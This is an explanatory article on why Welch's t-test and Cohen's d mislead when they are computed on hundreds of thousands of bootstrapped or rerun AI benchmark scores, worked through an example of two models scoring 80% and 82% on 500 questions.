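# Statistical significance and effect size when AI benchmark scores come from very large simulated samples

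## Benchmark scores, simulated scores and the two statistics used to compare them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that AI developers use to compare models. The result is usually the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, and readers tend to assume that the model with the higher score is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes an industry habit of printing the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Some analysts test this by having a computer generate thousands or hundreds of thousands of scores for each model. They then compare the two sets of scores using two standard statistics, whose meaning depends on where the scores came from. Welch's t-test assesses whether the averages differ, and Cohen's d measures how large the difference is.

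### How a score arises, and why it is uncertain

A benchmark has n distinct questions, and a run is one complete pass of a model over all of them. On most benchmarks, a right answer gets a mark of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, and the score is the average of the n marks. A model that gets 400 of 500 questions right scores 80%.

Chance affects that figure in two ways. The benchmark's builders could have written other, equally suitable questions, and the model would have found some of those easier and some harder. Miller therefore treats the n questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. The model's answers also vary, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation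 from the choice of questions data noise and the variation between answers prediction noise. Data noise can be ignored only when the listed questions are the only ones anyone cares about, as in a driving theory test with a published question bank.

The standard deviation and the standard error both measure spread and are easy to confuse. The standard deviation is the typical distance of individual values from their mean. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as a score, across many hypothetical repetitions of the whole study. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, says that the first describes the dispersion of the data and the second the precision of the mean. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing them among the most common data-entry errors in such reviews.

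If a model gets 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions right, every mark is 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from the mean of 0.5, so the standard deviation of the marks is 0.5. The standard error of the score is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 0.5/√100 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With 10,000 questions and half of them right, the standard deviation would still be 0.5, but the standard error would fall to 0.5 percentage points. For right-or-wrong marks, the general formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Wang adds a second model that gets 52 of the same 100 questions right. Even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question, the number it got right would typically vary by five from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two would be unremarkable.

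The square of a standard deviation is the variance, and it is convenient because independent sources of chance add up in it. Miller uses this to split the uncertainty of a score from one run:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here x is the model's probability of answering a question correctly, which varies by question, and σ² is the variance of its score on one question across attempts. E is the average over questions.

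Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation directly. They ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. In one configuration, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with single runs between 28.8% and 32.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for one such run. Subtracting the run-to-run variance from the total variance leaves a standard error of roughly 1.8 points from the choice of tasks, which rerunning the same 500 tasks would not reveal. Across all twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word), the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to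 zero did not help, since rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests still change the output.

Whether the choice of questions or new answers cause more variation seems to depend on whether one looks at single models' scores or at differences between models. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on question answering in several languages. For single models' scores, the standard deviation due to the choice of questions averaged between 0.59 and 1.24 points, and the standard deviation due to new answers averaged between 0.41 and 0.76. Wang looked at differences between two models on shared questions and typically found more variation from new answers. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of that shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

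### Three ways to make a large sample of scores

A simulated score is a benchmark score that a computer generates, either by reusing answers already collected or by having the model answer again. M is the number of simulated scores the analyst generates per model.

Resampling the questions, known as the ordinary bootstrap, takes the least computation of the methods. The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate the uncertainty of a result from the data in hand, and common evaluation software does it automatically. The procedure for one model is as follows.

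1. List the n marks that the model earned.
2. Draw n marks from the list at random, putting each back before the next draw. Some questions will turn up twice or more, and over a third will not turn up at all.
3. Average the drawn marks. The result is one resampled score.
4. Repeat the draw M times and take the standard deviation of the M resampled scores.

The figure from step 4, the standard deviation of the *resampled* scores, is the bootstrap estimate of the standard error of the *original* score.

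Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, uses data from a student who recorded the minutes of commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television. The mean was 9.21 minutes, with a standard error of 0.441 by the textbook formula and 0.416 from 10,000 bootstrap resamples. The bootstrap figure is lower because of a known bias, a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which would reduce it by about one part in a thousand with 500 observations. Using 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000 makes the standard error estimate more stable, but the resampled means stay centred on the observed mean and keep about the same spread. Hesterberg explains that the method uses resamples to gauge the accuracy of the original estimate, not "as if they were more real data".

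Resampling the answers requires more than one run, because with a single run all M resampled scores would be identical. *Benchmaxxing Series* (cstorm125, 2026), a blog post on dubious evaluation practice, describes a version with eight runs over 4,000 questions. To make one resampled score, the computer picks one of the eight recorded answers to each question at random and averages the 4,000 marks. The result is the score of a composite run that combines answers from different runs. Every composite includes each question exactly once, so the scores vary with the model's answers but not with the choice of questions. Increasing M adds no data to the 32,000 answers collected at the start.

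The two kinds of resampling can be combined, with some care. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed, simulated a model with a known accuracy answering 200 questions five times each. Resampling the questions and keeping all five answers with each gave 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Also resampling the answers within each question raised this to 98.9% and made the intervals about a third wider, because it counts the variation between answers roughly twice.

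In a fresh run, the model generates new answers. The analyst may change the random seed (the number that starts off the model's random choices) or reword or reformat the prompt. If the benchmark consists of conversations, another language model can play the customer, and each simulated customer takes the conversation in a different direction. Few sciences can repeat observations this way. Medical researchers, for example, cannot have a patient develop a disease a second time, as Indeed remarks.

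Of the three methods, only fresh runs add data. They give more information about how the model answers these n questions, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme case, with 52 identical runs for each pairing on a single coding task. This design is well suited to measuring variation between runs, but it doesn't show how the same systems would compare on another task. Miller calculates how quickly the benefit of extra runs diminishes, using "resampling" to mean having the model answer each question again. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Averaging over K runs divides only the 1/6 by K, so two runs reduce the variance of the score by a third and four runs by a half. Infinitely many runs would reduce it by two thirds,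 and any further reduction would require new questions.

Fresh runs also cost money. The 120 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that rate, 200,000 runs would use about 43 trillion tokens. Short multiple-choice questions are far cheaper to run than coding tasks, but a sample of hundreds of thousands of scores per model is still likely to consist of resampled scores, which a laptop can generate in seconds.

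### Welch's t-test and Cohen's d

Suppose there are two groups of values, with means x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and sizes N₁ and N₂. Welch's t-test is a test of whether the underlying means differ, and it allows the groups unequal variances. Its statistic is

t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

The numerator is the raw difference, in the units of the data. The denominator is the standard error of that difference. To turn t into a probability one also needs the degrees of freedom, which fix how heavy the tails of the reference distribution are:

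df = (s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)² / [ (s₁²/N₁)²/(N₁ − 1) + (s₂²/N₂)²/(N₂ − 1) ]

As *Multiple Contrast Tests in the Presence of Partial Heteroskedasticity* points out, the expression for the degrees of freedom depends on the two variances only through their ratio, and for two groups of N values each, its value always lies between N − 1 and 2(N − 1). Above a few hundred degrees of freedom, the reference distribution is practically the normal curve, on which a t above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05.

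The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups did not truly differ. In Hesterberg's television data, the basic channels carried 2.34 more minutes of commercials per half-hour than the extended ones. The p-value can be estimated by pooling all twenty values, labelling ten of them "basic" at random, computing the difference, and repeating this some ten thousand times. A difference of 2.34 or more in that direction occurs in 0.5% of the relabellings, so the p-value is about 0.01 when both directions are counted. Welch's formula applied to the same twenty values gives t ≈ 2.9 with 15.6 degrees of freedom, and also a p-value of about 0.01. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the two groups are equal, and a small p-value does not mean that the difference is large.

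Size is the business of Cohen's d, the difference between the means divided by a standard deviation. The usual choice pools the two groups:

d = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / s_pooled, with s_pooled = √( [(N₁ − 1)s₁² + (N₂ − 1)s₂²] / (N₁ + N₂ − 2) )

For the commercials, d is about 1.3, which means the means are 1.3 standard deviations apart. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* he acknowledged that these thresholds were arbitrary. The labels can also mislead. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates, which matters a great deal even if d is only 0.1. The value of d also depends on which measure of spread the difference is divided by. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a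 closely related statistic that came out at 14.1 instead of 3.1 because the analysts had divided by a standard error.

Liu, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments*, note that both statistics need just six quantities: two means, two variances and two counts. These quantities don't show how the values were produced. The t-test assumes that the values are independent observations. That is roughly true of twenty half-hours of television, but resampled scores all derive from the same answers, so the test is unreliable for them.

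### The example: 500 questions and 200,000 scores per model

Two models, A and B, each answer the same 500 questions once. Model A gets 400 right and scores 80%. Model B gets 410 right and scores 82%, so the raw difference is 2 percentage points. An analyst resamples the questions 200,000 times for A and, separately, 200,000 times for B, computes a score each time, and enters the two sets of scores into a statistics program.

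| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct questions (n) | 500 | 500 |
| Correct answers | 400 | 410 |
| Score | 80% | 82% |
| Resampled scores (M) | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The program receives 400,000 scores, all simulated from 1,000 marked answers. Can the analyst conclude that B is the better model on questions of this kind, and if so, by how much?

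## Why the p-value shrinks as more scores are simulated

When the analyst enters the 400,000 resampled scores for models A and B into Welch's t-test, the program returns a t of about 361. The exact p-value has more than 24,000 zeros after the decimal point, so most software prints 0. A textbook comparison of the two original scores, 80% and 82%, gives a p-value of about 0.42. Both calculations start from the same answers, and their p-values differ because of M, the number of scores generated per model.

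Raising M, the number of simulated scores, lowers the p-value for both fresh runs and resampled scores, but for different reasons. With fresh runs, the test's assumptions hold, and the problem is the hypothesis being tested. Resampled scores violate those assumptions, so the p-value is wrong.

### Fresh runs

Suppose the analyst could afford to run each model M times over the 500 questions, with new answers every time. If the scores of both models have the same standard deviation s, the denominator of Welch's formula becomes √(s²/M + s²/M), or s√(2/M), and

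t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / (s√(2/M)) = d√(M/2)

where d is Cohen's d, the raw difference divided by s. As M grows, d settles near a fixed value, because neither the average score nor the spread of scores depends on how many runs the analyst collects. The factor √(M/2) grows without limit. Unless the true d is exactly zero, t must eventually pass 1.96. Solving for d gives the smallest difference that counts as significant at a given M, which is 1.96√(2/M).

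| Runs per model (M) | Smallest significant d |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 |
| 200,000 | 0.006 |

DeepSWE-preview's score on 500 software tasks varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, so a d of 0.009 is a difference of 0.009 percentage points. A rival model would gain that much by solving one extra task about every 23 runs.

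The test is working correctly here. The runs are independent, so if the two models had exactly the same expected score on these questions, the test would give a false positive about 5% of the time, whether M was 100 or 100,000. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes a way to check this rate in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and the result depends on the random seed. The researcher trains one algorithm 2N times, randomly splits the results into two groups of N as though they came from two algorithms, and counts how often the test finds a difference. The false positive rate of Welch's test can slightly exceed its nominal level when the results are far from normally distributed, but this is a minor concern when each score is an average of hundreds of marks.

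Hardly anyone believes the hypothesis of exact equality to begin with. A model's expected score is the average of 500 probabilities, one per question, and two separately trained models would have to match on that average to the last decimal place. The statistician Joseph Berkson made the general point in 1938, in a passage reprinted in the online anthology *Everything Is Correlated*. He was discussing the chi-square test, which can measure how well a theoretical curve fits a set of observations. No real quantity follows the normal curve perfectly, so with enough observations (he suggested about 200,000) the p-value will always be tiny. Berkson concluded that the large-sample test "is no test at all", because its outcome is known in advance.

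Exact equality is sometimes a serious hypothesis, for example when a company moves a model to new hardware and promises that its behaviour will not change. A very large number of fresh runs would then be a sensible check. Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig (2018), in *Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples*, give random-number generators as a comparable case. Testers draw up to 100 million values from a generator because only huge samples reveal the small biases that matter there. They treat p-values down to 10⁻⁴ as inconclusive and reject a generator only at around 10⁻⁸.

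Another response is to limit M and keep the t-test. In *Beyond Arbitrary Replications*, Souto and Louzada Neto (2024) propose this for simulation studies that compare statistical methods. The researcher names the smallest effect worth detecting, and the computer adds runs until Welch's test has, for example, an 80% chance of finding an effect of that size. For agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, Secchi and Seri set a stricter standard of a 95% chance at a significance level of 0.01. They found that most such studies in organisational research had too few runs and that some had too many. Detecting a d of 0.2 between two groups takes roughly 390 runs per group under the first standard and 890 under the second. With 200,000 runs per model, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.009. Choosing M this way ties the result to a difference somebody cares about,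 but it depends on every additional score being a new observation.

### Resampled scores

The standard deviation of resampled scores is already an estimate of the original score's standard error. That is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 percentage points, for model A and 1.72 points for model B. For two independent samples, the right statistic divides the raw difference by the combined standard error:

z = (score_B − score_A) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 2 / √(1.79² + 1.72²) = 0.81

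A z of 0.81 corresponds to the p-value of 0.42. Because A and B answered the same questions, a paired comparison could detect a smaller difference between them, but it requires their scores on each question.

Welch's test takes the standard deviations of the resampled scores, treats them as the spread of M separate observations, and divides by √M to get a standard error:

t ≈ (score_B − score_A) / √(SE_A²/M + SE_B²/M) = √M × z

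When M is 200,000, √M is about 447, and multiplying it by 0.806 gives about 361. The standard errors of 1.79 and 1.72 points already include a division by √500 for the 500 questions. The test then divides again, by √200,000, even though the simulated scores contain no additional answers.

The test firmly rejects the hypothesis that the two sets of resampled scores come from distributions with the same mean. The means of those distributions are the observed scores, 80% (400 correct answers) and 82% (410), so the test shows only that the observed scores differ. About eight resampled scores per model are typically enough to show this. If B had answered 401 questions correctly instead of 410, z would be 0.08, but the one-question lead would still become significant at around 610 resampled scores per model. At 200,000, t would be about 35.

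Hofmann and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with a small experiment. They drew two samples of 50 values from one normal distribution, and a significance test correctly found no difference between them. They then fitted a normal curve to each sample and generated new values from each curve. With 50 new values per curve the test still found no difference, but with 500 it did. The curves differed slightly because the original samples had differed by chance, and the additional values allowed the test to detect that difference. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, a t-test on 500 new values per curve would report a difference about 55% of the time.

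Hesterberg allows a related procedure, drawing resamples of 200 from 100 observations, to predict how precise a study of 200 would be. Reporting the resulting confidence interval as a finding would overstate the precision that the 100 observations provide.

The calculation changes a little if the analyst resamples answers from several runs instead of resampling questions. With K recorded runs, each composite score varies about as much as a single run on the same questions, while the average of all K runs has a standard error smaller by a factor of √K. Welch's test divides the standard deviation by √M, where M is the number of composites, but it should divide by √K, so t is too large by a factor of √(M/K). For eight runs and 200,000 composites, that factor is 158, not counting the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

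Welch's adjustment for unequal variances does not fix this. A and B hardly differ in spread, and, more importantly, the adjustment works through the degrees of freedom. These come to about 399,000 in the example, but even the lowest possible value, 199,999, would leave the threshold at 1.96. The error is in the group sizes, which the adjustment takes as given. Each model has one observed score, whose standard error the bootstrap has estimated. Replacing M with 1 in the denominator for this reason gives 0.81 again.

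Miscounting independent observations distorts other tests in the same way. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of how to score classifiers' predicted probabilities, includes a deliberate example. It compares two settings on 90 pairs of results using the Wilcoxon test, which works with ranks and makes no assumption about variances. The pairs were not independent because two "selection modes" were readings of the same trained model, so counting all 90 overstated the effective sample size roughly tenfold. The average scores were 0.8136 and 0.8167, and the p-value was 0.034 after correction for running two tests. The difference was no longer significant when the comparison used the correct number of independent units.

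### How often equal models appear to differ

We need more than the size of t in one example to tell how often the procedure misleads. Suppose two models are equally good over the whole pool of possible questions, and each answers its own random set of n questions. Their observed scores will differ by chance, and the variance of that difference is V = SE_A² + SE_B².

1. The analyst resamples the questions independently for each model and averages M resampled scores. The difference between the two averages varies for two reasons: the original answers contribute V, and the resampling contributes V/M. The total is V(1 + 1/M).
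2. Welch's test compares this difference with a standard error of √(V/M), which accounts for the resampling alone.
3. Dividing V(1 + 1/M) by V/M gives the variance of t, which is M + 1. In a valid test it would be about 1.

So t follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(M + 1), and the false-positive rate at the usual threshold is

2(1 − Φ(1.96/√(M + 1)))

where Φ is the proportion of the standard normal curve that lies below a given value.

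| Resampled scores per model (M) | Typical t for the 80% and 82% example | False-positive rate for equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.4 | 72% |
| 100 | 8.1 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 57 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 361 | over 99% |

The formula does not include the number of questions, so a benchmark of 50,000 questions would have the same false-positive rate as one of 500, although the differences the test wrongly reported would be smaller.

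The formula treats scores as continuous, but two models that each get about 80% of 500 questions right will tie exactly about 3% of the time, and a tie rarely produces a significant result. If each question is marked 0 or 1 on a benchmark of that size, the rate of significant results therefore levels off near 97%. The formula also assumes that the models answer separate sets of questions. If they answer the same questions and their marks have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of t is M/2 + 1 and the rate at M = 30 drops from 72% to 62%, though it still climbs towards 100% as M increases.

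### Tests on a single bootstrap sample

The closest published result concerns a milder version of the mistake. *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2016) examines what happens when a researcher draws one bootstrap sample from a data set and runs an ordinary significance test on it as if it were the original data. Researchers in medical statistics do this when they rank genes or check a model's stability by repeating an analysis on many bootstrap samples and computing a new p-value for each.

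For a test of whether a mean equals some fixed value, they proved that the statistic has a variance of 2 instead of 1 when it is computed on a bootstrap sample. The original sample varies around the true population, which contributes 1, and the bootstrap sample varies around the original sample, which contributes another 1. In an earlier technical report, Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014) showed the same result by simulation. They drew 1,000 values from a normal distribution, computed the statistic, drew a bootstrap sample, computed the statistic again, and repeated this 500,000 times. The variances were 1.0009 for the original samples and 2.0011 for the bootstrap samples.

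With twice the variance and an unchanged threshold, a nominal false-positive rate of 5% becomes 17%. A nominal 1% becomes 7%.

Janitza and colleagues also tried the practice on health survey data for 1,914 Americans. They shuffled the blood levels of a protein that indicates inflammation, which removed any real connection with the 28 other variables, and tested each variable for an association. On the shuffled data, an average of 1.36 of the 28 tests were significant, close to the 1.4 that a 5% error rate predicts. On bootstrap samples of the shuffled data, the average was 6.12, or 22% of the tests. This is somewhat worse than the 17% for a simple mean, but they used a different test here, a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two models fit.

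Their result matches the false-positive formula at M = 1, where the variance of t is 2 and the rate is 17%. But Janitza and colleagues tested the n individual observations in one bootstrap sample, so the test still divided by √n, which is about right for a data set of that size. The only error was to ignore one additional layer of chance, and this only doubles the variance of t, however large n becomes. The analyst with 200,000 resampled scores averages each bootstrap sample and uses the averages as data. The standard error in the test then shrinks with every added score, while the chance difference between the original samples stays the same, so the variance of t is 200,001 instead of 2.

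Neither result is evidence against the bootstrap itself. Janitza and colleagues distinguish the practice they criticise from proper bootstrap tests, which use the spread of many resampled results to judge the single original result.

### Whether to test simulation results at all

Some researchers would stop using t-tests on simulated scores altogether. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) object to ecologists running a computer model under several settings and reporting a p-value for the difference. Statistical power depends on the number of runs, which is easy to increase, so a modeller can "literally choose the desired p-value by setting the number of runs". The modeller also wrote different settings into the program, so the hypothesis of no difference is false from the start, and a non-significant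 result can only mean that there were too few runs.

White and colleagues' main example is a model of a rocky reef with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweeds. The modellers wanted to know whether the choice among three mathematical forms for the lobsters' feeding mattered. They ran 8,000 simulations and analysed nearly 24,000 results with a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests for differences among several groups on several measurements. The F-statistic was 67.5 and the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵. The modellers acknowledged that this was due to the sample size, compared the results by eye, and decided that the form of feeding had little effect. They were probably right, because the form of feeding explains only about 0.6% of the variation if the F-statistic is treated as coming from an ordinary analysis of variance. White and colleagues agree with ignoring the p-value, but would have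 preferred that the modellers measure the effect size and compare it with a threshold for ecological importance set in advance. They suspect that a reviewer demanded the test, because reviewers had asked White and colleagues for similar ones.

White and colleagues accept some uses of statistics in simulation studies. An analysis of variance can show which factor contributes most to the variation in the output, as long as researchers don't report its p-values. They approve of a study of drifting larvae in the Baltic Sea that used it this way, with three runs for each of 216 combinations of conditions. They also accept tests when a simulation imitates the collection of real data, for instance to find out how many field samples are needed to detect an effect or whether a new statistical method works. Finally, they allow statistical comparisons of simulated output with real observations, but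 warn that the standard tests can mislead there too.

Troitzsch, in *Simulation Experiments and Significance Tests*, argues that the interesting result of a simulation is the size of an effect, not its existence. Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, repeat the objection that significance is only a matter of enough runs, and propose a stopping rule in place of the p-value. The modeller adds one run at a time, recalculates the variance divided by the mean, and stops when that ratio has barely changed for a set number of runs in a row. An analyst could use this rule to judge when a bootstrap standard error has stabilised, but its threshold depends on the units, because writing scores as percentages instead of fractions multiplies the ratio by 100. The rule also does not make a t-test on resampled scores valid, whatever M it picks.

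Hofmann and colleagues accept the mathematics of White's argument but think it misses the main problem. They think even saying that a simulated sample is easy to enlarge concedes too much, because the extra values carry no new evidence. They imagine a barber who wants to know whether hiring a second barber would be profitable. He tries out an applicant for one day, fits a queueing model to that day's customers, runs it 1,000 times and gets a p-value of 0.001. The day may have been unusual, and no number of runs can correct for that. An effect size calculated from the same runs would have the same defect.

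When an ecologist reruns the reef model, everything that varies in the model varies again, but when an analyst reruns model B on the same 500 benchmark questions, only the answers are new. We already know whether two models are exactly equal on these questions, but not which would do better on other questions of the same kind. More runs on the same questions help to answer that only up to a point.

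Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured that point for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval around a score (the range of values compatible with the data) by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The researchers also found that treating a model's 495 runs on individual problems as independent trials gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99.

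Repetition can help more when comparing two models on the same questions. Wang followed two versions of a model that started training from the same point. Version B scored higher than version A throughout training on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but this consistent lead is weaker evidence than it looks on a graph because the tasks were the same every time. A paired comparison with one answer per task gave a z of 1.7. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This gain is genuine because the z-statistic still includes the variation between tasks.

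Welch's test on fresh runs is valid for the fixed list of questions, but not for the wider pool, because it leaves out the variation due to the choice of questions. Let r be the variance of the difference due to the choice of questions, divided by the variance due to new answers in a single run. If two models are equal over the pool and each has M fresh runs, the variance of t is 1 + rM. On MATH500, a set of math problems, Wang found that the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers, which puts r below ¼. At r = ¼, equal models would test as significantly different 70% of the time with 100 fresh runs each, and 90% of the time with 1,000.

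White's advice is therefore complete only for readers who care about nothing beyond the tasks on the list, such as a set of famous open problems that someone wants solved. In that case, enough fresh runs will determine the difference as precisely as anyone needs, and a significance test adds nothing. Most benchmarks are meant to support broader conclusions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the error intervals reported for MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI systems on research and engineering work, reflect only the variation between reruns, and it advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

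Two models are never exactly equal over the wider pool either, so a test based on 500 questions also tests a hypothesis known to be false. But someone choosing between A and B wants to know which one is ahead, and 500 questions may be too few to tell. For the two models in the example, the independent-samples calculation gives B a 2-point advantage, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9 to 6.9. Welch's formula, applied to the 200,000 resampled scores per model, gives an interval from 1.99 to 2.01.

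## What Cohen's d measures when it is computed on simulated scores

The usual advice to readers who distrust a tiny p-value is to look at an effect size as well. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* illustrates why with two groups that have means of 10 and 12 and standard deviations of 5. A t-test gives a p-value of 0.65 with 3 values per group and 0.000001 with 300 per group, but Cohen's d is 0.4 in both cases.

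People who evaluate language models have taken up this advice. In *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025) describe IBM software that returns an effect size with every p-value. They argue that effect sizes better reflect the practical size of a difference and don't become significant merely because the sample is large. An appendix to *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) also recommends d for judging practical significance "independent of sample size".

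On simulated scores, d does not depend on M, the number of scores per model, but it may depend on other things. With 200,000 resampled scores each for models A and B, d is 1.14. It would stay close to 1.14 with 1,000 scores per model or with a million, whereas t grows with √M. A d above 0.8 is large by Cohen's labels, so the analyst can report a large effect and a p-value of 0 even though B answered only ten more questions correctly than A out of 500.

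### How d becomes a test statistic

The numerator of d is always the 2-percentage-point difference between the models, so the result depends on which standard deviation the analyst divides by. One choice is the standard deviation of each model's 500 marks, which is 0.400 for A and 0.384 for B. These pool to 0.392, so d is 0.02/0.392, or about 0.05, well below the 0.2 that Cohen called "small".

Now take the resampled scores. Their standard deviations are the two standard errors, SE_A and SE_B, so with equal numbers of scores per model the pooled value is √((SE_A² + SE_B²)/2). Putting this into the formula for d gives

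d = (score_B − score_A) / √((SE_A² + SE_B²)/2) = √2 × (score_B − score_A) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √2 × z

Cohen's d computed on simulated scores is the ordinary significance test statistic z for the two original scores, multiplied by √2. In the example, z is 0.81, so d is 1.14.

Cohen's d across resampled scores therefore depends on a sample size, the number of questions (n). Each standard error is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n, so d across resampled scores is √n times d across single answers. The figures below show how d would change if A and B kept their scores of 80% and 82% on benchmarks of other lengths.

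| Questions (n) | d, single answers | d, resampled scores | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 2.28 | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 5.10 | 3.61 | 0.0003 |

Cohen's labels are misleading on this scale. A "large" d of 0.8 corresponds to a z of 0.57 and a p-value of 0.57, which is far from significant. Significance at the 0.05 level requires a d of 2.77. If two equally good models answer separate sets of questions, d across resampled scores will exceed 0.8 in either direction 57% of the time. It will be smaller than 0.2, Cohen's threshold for a small effect, only 11% of the time.

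A confidence interval around d doesn't help if the analyst counts simulated scores as observations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal representations, gives the usual standard error of d for groups of n₁ and n₀ observations:

SE_d = √( (n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀)) )

With 200,000 simulated scores in each group, the 95% interval for Cohen's d between A and B runs from 1.13 to 1.15. The two original scores, based on 500 questions each, give a much wider interval, from −1.6 to 3.9.

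*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026), which evaluates how many worked examples to put in a prompt, seems to report this kind of d. Dwivedi and Soni had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories and scored them by macro-F1, an average over the categories that balances missed articles against wrongly included ones. They drew 10,000 bootstrap samples for each score. Two examples raised Gemini Flash Lite's score from 0.886 to 0.922, with a d of 1.70, and eight examples raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.845 to 0.897, with a d of 2.14. Both d values are "very large" on the paper's scale, but the permutation tests, which shuffle the predictions between the two conditions, gave p-values of 0.23 and 0.12.

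Dividing the two values of d by √2 gives z-statistics of 1.20 and 1.51, and p-values of 0.23 and 0.13. The match suggests that the denominator was the spread of the bootstrap scores, although Dwivedi and Soni define it as the spread of contributions from individual articles. Their most extreme result also suggests this. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.525 with no examples to 0.866 with two, and they report a d of 10.98, which they attribute to near-zero variance with no examples. But right-or-wrong marks vary most when half the answers are right, so the marks with no examples had close to the maximum spread. Computed on single answers, d would be roughly 0.8. The improvement is real, but 10.98 has no useful interpretation as an effect size.

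Sälevä and colleagues define their "effect size" as the average difference between two models divided by its standard error, and they treat values above about 2 as significant. In one comparison, on finding names in text, one language model led another by 12.24 points over 61 datasets, with an effect size of 41.70. When they drew 10 of the 61 datasets at random each time, to allow for the choice of datasets, the same lead had an effect size of 3.61. It is reasonable for a measure of evidence to fall when the calculation allows for more uncertainty, but a reader who took it for a measure of magnitude would think that most of the lead had vanished.

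### Other denominators

An analyst can also divide the same lead by other spreads. The table gives d for a 2-point lead, using a plausible value for each spread.

| Values that supply the spread | Size of the spread | d | What d expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 39 points | 0.05 | The lead relative to the variation among right and wrong marks; fixed by the two scores |
| Resampled scores | 1.75 points | 1.1 | Strength of evidence for a lead, as √2 times z; grows with √n |
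| Fresh runs | 1.0 point | 2.0 | How regularly a run of B beats a run of A on these questions; also grows with √n |
| Prompt variants | 1.4 to 16 points | 0.1 to 1.4 | The lead relative to the effect of changing the prompt |
| Per-question differences | 14 to 62 points | 0.03 to 0.14 | How consistent the lead is from question to question |

The figure for fresh runs uses the run-to-run spread of DeepSWE-preview on its 500 software tasks. A d based on this spread has a practical meaning for someone who will use the model on exactly these questions, but it can be very large even when the lead is small. In *Why only Micro-F1?*, Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran each of several systems five times on the task of identifying how two things named in a sentence are related. They reported d because significance "just depends on the number of runs". On one dataset, a system called PTR scored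 72.5 and its rival 71.5, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. This one-point lead gave a d of 2.8, which they classed as "huge", a label that a later author added to Cohen's scale for values above 2.0.

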